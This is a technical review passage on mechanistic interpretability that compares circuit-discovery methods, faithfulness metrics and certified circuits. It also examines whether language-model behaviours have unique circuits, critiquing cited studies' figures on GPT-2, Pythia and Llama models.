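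For Qwen on the indirect-object task, this method had a CMD of 0.04, compared with 0.05 for EAP and 0.01 for the input version of EAP-IG. On the colour questions, it had 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.05. Saurez and colleagues present the method as evidence that answer tokens carry information about circuits, and don't claim that it beats gradient methods. Similar CMDs only partly support the claim about answer tokens, because the score depends heavily on circuits with a fifth or half of the edges.

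Their figures also show that comparing scores between papers is risky. They report a CMD of 0.05 for EAP on Qwen's indirect-object task, while Arad and colleagues report 0.15. They report a CPR of 0.97 instead of 1.85 for the input version of EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small, probably because they used the same circuits for both CPR and CMD. One entry for OPT-1.3B has a CPR of 1.50 and a CMD of 0.00, which a single set of circuits cannot produce.

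### Learning to search

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one search procedure and reuse it on new behaviours. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small (four variants each of the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks) and kept seven others for testing, including subject-verb agreement and simple syllogisms.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first narrows the model's roughly 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. A neural network, called the policy, then removes edges step by step. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything leaving one component, or stop. After every cut, the system patches the removed edges and measures

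faithfulness = 1 − circuit's KL divergence / empty circuit's KL divergence.

The reward for a cut is the change it makes to

w × share of candidates removed − λ × shortfall below the target faithfulness.

Cutting 30 of 3,000 edges raises the first term by 0.01w. If the cut also pushes faithfulness 0.02 below the target, the second term subtracts 0.02λ. Since λ is much larger than w, this penalty is far larger than the gain.

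The comparison with other methods uses the smallest circuit each method finds with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. For EAP-IG, the table gives the better result from two metrics. MechRL finds its circuits for the last three behaviours after 80 rounds of extra training on each behaviour.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 211 edges | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
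| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 | Not reached | 290 |
| Capitals of countries | Not reached | 3,000 | Not reached |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of ten behaviours. The exception was capitals, where its best circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.72. MechRL came close to the target there, with 650 edges and a faithfulness of 0.89. EAP-IG did well on behaviours that depend on a few strong connections but needed thousands of edges for others. MIB's published ranking doesn't include ACDC, and its scores would reflect little of this difference, since circuits of 100 and 1,000 edges both fall in the range that hardly affects them.

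MechRL transfers to new behaviours. Without further training, its circuits for the seven held-out behaviours had faithfulness scores from about 0.83 to nearly 1. After further training, its circuits were smaller than those from a policy trained from scratch for more than twice as long. Khadka also reports that the circuits contain most of the heads earlier researchers named, such as 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit with several hundred edges can include a large share of the model's 144 heads.

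Reusing the policy has not yet saved computation. Applying it takes about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took around 600,000. It would have to be applied to roughly 100 new behaviours before it saved runs overall, and only if users skipped the extra training, which takes another 40,000 runs per behaviour. The initial selection of 3,000 edges also limits the method. Khadka had to exclude induction because a faithful circuit was possible only with about 16,000 candidates, half the edges in the model.

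Tan and colleagues take a different approach to reuse with Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a graph neural network on known circuits and applies it to new models. For each new model, GCL needs about as much computation as EAP, plus the computation to run the trained network. MIB's ranking of pretrained models does not include GCL, but Tan and colleagues applied MIB's behavioural scores to their small test models, so readers can compare how well GCL finds the right edges with how well its circuits preserve the model's output.

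GCL's median AUROC of 0.946 was close to the best, behind EAP-IG and the adapted PGExplainer. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one, the results were less impressive:

| Method | Median precision | Median recall | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
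| GCL | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Precision is the share of selected edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that are selected. By these medians, nearly half of GCL's selected edges were wrong despite its high AUROC. This can happen because true edges make up only about 6% of the edges in the median model.

The AUROCs depended on the circuit sizes used to compute them. EAP-IG had the highest median with MIB's ten sizes, but with every possible cut-off, ACDC had the highest at 0.979, followed by EAP-IG at 0.975 and EAP at 0.960. MIB's sizes suit large models better than these small ones. The test models' graphs have a median of 262 edges, and 0.1% of that is less than one edge, so the smallest circuits are usually empty.

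EAP recovered more of the true edges in circuits of limited size than subnetwork probing on edges did, but its average CMD was more than three times as high. Subnetwork probing trains its mask to preserve the model's output, which is close to what CMD measures, whereas GCL learns to predict which edges belong to the known circuit. Tan and colleagues point out that a subgraph can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the known circuit's edges.

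## Experiments on whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

Ranking methods by faithfulness makes sense only if the circuit with the higher score is usually the better one. Two studies from 2024 gave reasons to doubt this, and a later study tested it directly on pairs of circuits.

### How far one circuit's score can move

Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind every faithfulness score, such as whether to ablate components or edges, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

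Miller and colleagues then re-evaluated the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although they described the circuit as connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position instead of the specified ones. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

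The faithfulness score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. On single prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

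Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form in which it was described, so a circuit given as a list of edges should be tested by ablating edges. They see no single correct answer for most of the other choices. Their results show that a faithfulness score such as 87% means little without the details of the test. The results don't settle whether faithfulness ranks circuits correctly once everyone uses the same test, because changing the test might raise or lower all scores together.

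### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits have the properties that an ideal circuit should have. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts and do worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is patched out, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
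- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
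| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is a poor measure of a circuit's quality. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one that is off by 5 in either direction equally often would pass. All three tests also treat a circuit as good unless there is enough evidence against it, so a flawed circuit can pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens for the first two tests.

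Their most useful result came from removing edges gradually, starting with the least important. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. Unnecessary edges like these lower the AUROC of even a perfect method.

Both circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model. This comparison is easier than it sounds, because a random 90% of the edges would almost certainly leave out some that the task needs. In the opposite test, which removes the circuit, patching the entire model strangely did less damage on these two tasks than patching only the circuit, although this didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

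### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested how often the worse of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They started from the hand-traced circuits for indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms, and from the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. To make alternatives of the same size, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of each circuit's components with randomly chosen ones from the model. The components were edges, except in the acronym circuit, where they were attention heads.

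They measured two things for each circuit:

1. Its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, using the KL divergence from the full model under resampling, mean or zero ablation.
2. Its held-out agreement, which is how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. This always used resampling, with replacement activations from three different prompts in turn. For greater-than, they counted valid years instead.

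A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the lower held-out agreement. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits. The figures in brackets are the average loss in held-out agreement, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
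| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zero ablation on the greater-than task, faithfulness was no better than chance at picking the circuit with higher agreement. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of the reference circuit's edges, 26 of the 30 resulting circuits scored better than the reference but gave fewer valid answers. On the InterpBench models, the misranking rate was between 0.7% and 16.3% under resampling but reached 70% under zero ablation. This fits the earlier finding that components outside an InterpBench circuit may supply constants that zero ablation removes.

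Across the four pretrained-model tasks, resampling errors were mostly small, with a median loss of one percentage point. Only 0.7% of all pairs were misranked with a loss of five points or more, compared with 21% under zero ablation. Under resampling, no edited circuit outscored its reference while being five or more points worse.

### Circuits from real search methods

Edited circuits may not resemble the ones that researchers actually have to choose between. Geng and colleagues therefore ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and subnetwork probing on edges 30 times per task, each time with different prompts, and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. They then compared circuits found by the same method. The misranking rates on the four pretrained-model tasks were:

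| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

These resampling rates are two to five times as high as those for most of the edited circuits, but the errors are smaller, with a median loss of 0.67 points. A method's repeated runs tend to produce circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. EAP-IG's circuits, for instance, averaged 98.1% agreement on indirect objects and 99.7% valid answers on greater-than, so its high misranking rate doesn't mean it finds bad circuits.

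Changing the metric didn't help much. Under resampling, the misranking rate across all four methods was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a probability difference. The logit difference has an extra problem, because Geng and colleagues count a larger value as better even if it exceeds the full model's, much as CPR does. In 8.5% of comparisons, counting all three types of ablation, every metric favoured the worse circuit, so agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee the right choice.

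### Altered inputs as a cause

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to context distortion, their name for the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive during ablation. Suppose a component in the circuit outputs max(0, u − w), where u comes from inside the circuit and w from outside. On the original prompt, u is 3 and w is 2, so the output is 1. If ablation changes w to 4, the output falls to 0, although u and the component are unchanged. A circuit that depends on w could then score worse than a less accurate circuit that doesn't depend on it.

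To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a percentage point in held-out agreement, and faithfulness picked the wrong one on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored some of the ablated signals to the values that the intact model computes on the same prompt. They restored the same signals for both circuits wherever both excluded them, and left the circuits themselves unchanged.

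The search tried ten random sets of signals at each of five sizes, from 80% of the receiving components down to 5%. A set counted as a repair only if it reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts. The search found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. For 60 pairs, a set of the smallest size was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

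That number is less impressive than it looks, because each pair had up to 50 chances. If a random set had a 10% chance of reversing any ranking, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, but the calculation shows why the experiment needs a control, such as running the same search on correctly ranked pairs to see how often it makes them wrong. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. The experiment shows that rankings depend on the signals from outside the circuit, but not that the intact signals are especially good at correcting them.

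### Is held-out agreement the right standard?

The case against faithfulness also depends on held-out agreement being a better measure of a circuit, and there are several reasons to question that.

A circuit can closely match the full model's probabilities and still give a different answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Only B gives the model's answer, but its KL divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.007 for A. On this prompt, A reproduces the model's behaviour far more closely. If circuits are judged by whether they match the model's answers, a preference for A would count towards a misranking, even though KL divergence correctly measures how closely the probabilities match.

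Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can disagree for this reason, but argue that the disagreement matters in practice only if it leads researchers to choose circuits that reproduce substantially fewer answers. By that standard, the zero-ablation results are serious, but most of the resampling results are not. The study counts even the smallest measurable difference as a misranking. On a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point difference is three answers out of 300, and another hundred test prompts might reverse the order of many circuit pairs that close.

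The test also favours resampling, because held-out agreement always uses it. The 53.4% figure for greater-than therefore compares a score under zero ablation with a standard under resampling. Miller and colleagues showed that the two ablations can require different circuits, since zero ablation removes information that all the prompts share. A circuit that does well under one and badly under the other may just be missing the part that supplies this information. The figure is good evidence that researchers shouldn't use zero ablation to choose a circuit for use under resampling, but weaker evidence that the zero-ablation score is a bad way to choose one for use under zero ablation.

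Context distortion is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement when both measures use resampling. The held-out answers then also come from components with altered inputs, so they aren't an undistorted standard for judging the score. Some of the disagreement must come from the difference between answers and probabilities, or from chance differences between the two sets of prompts.

Geng and colleagues defend their standard by noting that the known InterpBench circuits reach 97% to 100% agreement, and that agreement generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. On indirect objects, it fell from 99% to 48% when they replaced three quarters of the edges. But the docstring reference reaches only 34%, and in one InterpBench model, replacing three quarters of the known circuit lowered agreement only from 97% to 90%. They concede that a circuit can match the model's answers without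 containing its mechanism, and they limit their claim to behaviour. They present restoration as a diagnostic, not a new score, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

The study's best-supported conclusions are that researchers shouldn't choose between circuits based on small differences in faithfulness, and that changing the ablation can turn small errors into large ones. MIB's rankings are less vulnerable to the second problem because CPR and CMD use counterfactual activations throughout.

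### Reporting several diagnostics

One response is to stop relying on a single score. CircuitKIT, a library from Seth and colleagues, runs six diagnostics with one command to assess whether a circuit is stable and robust as well as faithful, and it provides matched baselines. According to the paper, MIB supports two of the six diagnostics. The paper describes a further check of how much the search result varies, which a study can't show if it reports only one circuit.

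The diagnostics run on any model the TransformerLens library can load, including more than 200 architectures, so they are practical for current open-weight language models. A panel of diagnostics is most useful when its checks can fail for different reasons. Three metrics computed from the same ablated run share any errors the ablation introduces. For example, all three were wrong in 8.5% of comparisons. If the diagnostics disagree, researchers still have to decide which one matters for their purpose.

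### Circuits with provable guarantees

A more ambitious response is to prove that a circuit matches the model over a whole range of conditions, instead of testing it on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for small image networks. They certify two kinds of robustness:

- **Input robustness:** for every input in a small region around the given images, the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's. The components outside the circuit have fixed values.
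- **Patching robustness:** on the given images, the circuit stays within the tolerance whichever values the outside components take, as long as some input in the region could produce those values.

To prove input robustness, the method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then calculates bounds on how far apart the two outputs can be. For patching robustness, the two halves get separate inputs, and in the circuit's half, components outside the circuit take their values from the model's half. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee.

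Hadad and colleagues compared the certified search with the same search using ordinary checks on sample images. The table shows the results for input robustness. Every circuit from the certified search was robust by construction.

| Images | Components in the network | Robust circuits, ordinary search | Average size, ordinary search | Average size, certified search | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
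| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so in these networks a few extra components were enough to make a fragile circuit robust. The ordinary search took less than a second, while certifying patching robustness took about 90 minutes per circuit for the largest network.

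They also study which conditions guarantee that a circuit is minimal. In a network that computes A − B + C, where all three components output the same number x, removing any one component changes the answer. A search that tests one component at a time, as ACDC does, therefore keeps all three, even though A and B cancel out and C alone gives the right answer. This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack that property, and Shi and colleagues saw the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness both rise and fall as they removed edges.

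Hadad and colleagues prove that certifying both kinds of robustness together can provide the missing property under two conditions. The range of inputs used for patching must include the range used for testing, and any mixture of activations from two inputs must be one that a single input could produce. The second condition is hard to meet because activations in an early layer largely determine those in later ones. Even when both conditions hold, the search guarantees only that no smaller faithful circuit lies inside the one it found, so a smaller one could exist elsewhere in the network.

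Small groups of components whose removal always breaks faithfulness set a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so the smallest set with a member from every group can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In some runs on handwritten digits, the search found a faithful circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

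None of these networks is a transformer, and the largest has 72 components. Even GPT-2 Small has 156, and each proof would have to cover a much larger computation. The robustness experiments also certify each circuit around only three images. For text, researchers would first have to decide which continuous region around a prompt is worth certifying, since most points near a token's encoding don't correspond to any token.

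## Experiments on whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Scoring a method by how well it recovers a reference circuit assumes that only one circuit is right. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this into question by reporting two circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Each picks the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges. If the first were the reference, a method that returned the second would have a precision of 7% and a recall of 8%, so it would fail the benchmark.

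That verdict would be unfair if the model really uses both circuits. But a search through 32,000 edges might assemble a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses in some other way.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subgraph with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 subgraphs gave the right answer for every input.

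They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, and often more than one reading fit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

Starting from an algorithm and searching for where the network implements it also didn't give a unique answer. For just two algorithms for computing XOR, the search found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

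The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number, but only up to about four functions.

These counts exaggerate the variety of circuits, because adding a useless edge to a working circuit makes another working circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it is useful even if others do so equally well. Tests based on interventions or faithfulness allow for several such explanations, unlike an AUROC computed against one reference circuit.

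### Two circuits that barely overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives in a pretrained model by training masks over its edges, with every unselected edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they trained a new mask with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

loss = task loss + size penalty + completeness penalty + overlap penalty.

The completeness penalty is meant to ensure that the model fails without the circuit. Repeating the procedure gave 20 circuits, and the set of edges they all shared shrank as more circuits were included. Another circuit had only three edges, and good circuits could still be found when any one of the three was ruled out.

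Two random circuits as large as the original pair would share about 46 edges, so an overlap of 96 is small but about twice what chance would give. The bigger problem is that removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were a separate mechanism at work in the ordinary model, it should have kept working. Perhaps the shared edges are indispensable, or zeroing the first circuit's other edges disrupted the rest of the model.

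The three-edge circuit is also hard to accept as a description of the model. A path of three edges passes through at most two components, but Wang and colleagues traced a chain through three types of head (duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover). Chen and colleagues mainly show that many subgraphs can do the task when run alone, although they regard non-uniqueness as a feature of the model's normal operation.

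### Variation from sample to sample

Circuits may also differ because the search used different prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when a few prompts change.

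One study reran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets and measured overlap, the share of edges in either of two circuits that appear in both. Overlap averaged 56% across three models and three tasks, compared with 79% for newly generated datasets and 80% for paraphrased prompts. Resampling probably changed the circuits more than writing new prompts did because sampling with replacement leaves only about 63% of the original prompts in each set, with some repeated. The paraphrase average excludes one task, subject–verb agreement.

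Some of the circuits matched the model too poorly to be evidence about uniqueness. On the Mary-and-John task in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, seven search settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The greater-than task provides better evidence, because two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts but shared only about three edges.

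### The same task with common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their sequence-copying task, a prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four bands, based on how often words occur in the training data, and matched word lengths across bands. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran three ACDC searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

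| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Two searches on the same band gave circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the circuits shared well under half their edges, but each worked nearly as well on the other bands as on the band used to find it.

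The circuits also have a common core. In models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since the edges left recovered only 14% in the largest model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help on the others. Adding such edges to the five-condition core of Pythia 1.4B raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points, or 97% as much, on the others. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The added edges were therefore probably all of the circuit's edges outside the core, including those shared with some of the other bands. If so, the 97% figure repeats the table's comparison of whole circuits.

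In the largest model, accuracy depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. The circuits from the rarer bands were larger and contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. There may therefore be no second mechanism, and ACDC may have dropped edges that matter more for rare words from the smaller circuits.

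In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time. This figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model and 11 of 12 in another. The vector probably already contains the answer that late in the model, so the swap would transfer the answer however the model had computed it. The transfer of whole circuits is stronger evidence that the bands share a mechanism.

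### Edges that the circuit didn't include

How researchers test a list of edges can hide these differences in structure. An edge-level test keeps only the edges on the list. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge on the list. If a head has 400 outgoing edges and three are on the list, the source-level test keeps all 400.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core of edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, the core's accuracy rose from about 12% at the edge level to 97% at the source level, an increase of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. Two circuits with quite different edges can look equally good at the source level because they involve the same components. This supports Miller and colleagues' advice to test a circuit in the form in which it was described.

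### A control with two rules

Good transfer between bands would mean little if the procedure missed real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last token and copies what followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and gives an answer it memorised for the last token during training.

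Seven of ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used different components. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

They ran the full procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes alone, and accuracy fell to 58% when a circuit for one rule was tested on the other. Guessing would give 50%, because each test compared the answers under the two rules.

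The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. This is an easy case, and the control doesn't show that the procedure would detect two mechanisms built from similar heads.

A second experiment on subject–verb agreement again found good transfer between frequency bands, but the circuits from rarer words were no longer consistently larger. The difference in direction was reversed in four of the five models.

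### When changing the prompts does matter

Other changes to the prompts have larger effects. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or putting them in the passive voice. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 54% |
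| Only one does | 86 | 55% |
| Neither does | 7 | 45% |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for different mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may include more of a shared mechanism than the other. Overlap was almost the same for two-way and one-way transfer, so measuring overlap can't replace the transfer test.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about objects in boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined edges from these two circuits.

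Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. Their method, ACC++, uses one run of the model to find the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by whether the answer came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia 160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

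Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals. When the answer came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When the answer came first, that signal couldn't work, and 9.9 seems to have relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on the other. Still, a model can use the same heads in different ways on two prompts, and a score based on a list of heads would miss the difference.

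### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that a task's circuit should be consistent, meaning most of it recurs from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning it matters more for its own task than for others. They tested six tasks on five models.

They took the top 10% of components for each prompt as that prompt's circuit, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Consistency is the median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy on a task falls when they remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons, and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different backward signal.

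| Method and unit | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| RelP, components | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| RelP, neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were stable but hardly specific to their task. Many of these components are MLP layers that are necessary for almost everything the model does. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A method could score well against a component-level reference by returning such layers for any task, so a benchmark should also check the method's answers on an unrelated task.

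The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

The overlap figure can even depend on how tied scores are handled. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers trained to write steps of simple proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 67% when they broke ties by list order and 3% when they broke them at random. Many heads had equal scores, so the fixed order had put the same heads on both lists.

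Removing components gave clearer evidence. Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining two rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

### Unstable methods or redundant models

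When two searches return different circuits, the method may be unstable, or the model may have more than one way to do the task. The copying experiments provide direct evidence of instability. At most 2% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges found in every condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find.

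More prompts should reduce this noise, but agreement between searches wouldn't prove that there is only one circuit. When either of two heads is enough, ACDC can keep the same one every time because it tests them in a fixed order. A penalty on overlap makes the search look for alternatives. Researchers then have to find out whether the model uses them, which they can do by removing the edges that are unique to each circuit:

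| Edges removed from the full model | If those edges are needless | If each circuit has its own working route |
|---|---|---|
| Those only in circuit A | Still works | Still works |
| Those only in circuit B | Still works | Still works |
| Both sets | Still works | Fails |

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that only targeted removals from several circuits could establish this kind of redundancy, and they leave the question open. Their results are evidence against complete duplicates. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so nothing outside the circuit could do the task alone, unless the patched-in signals overrode a weaker route. Redundancy within a circuit is better established, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are one example.
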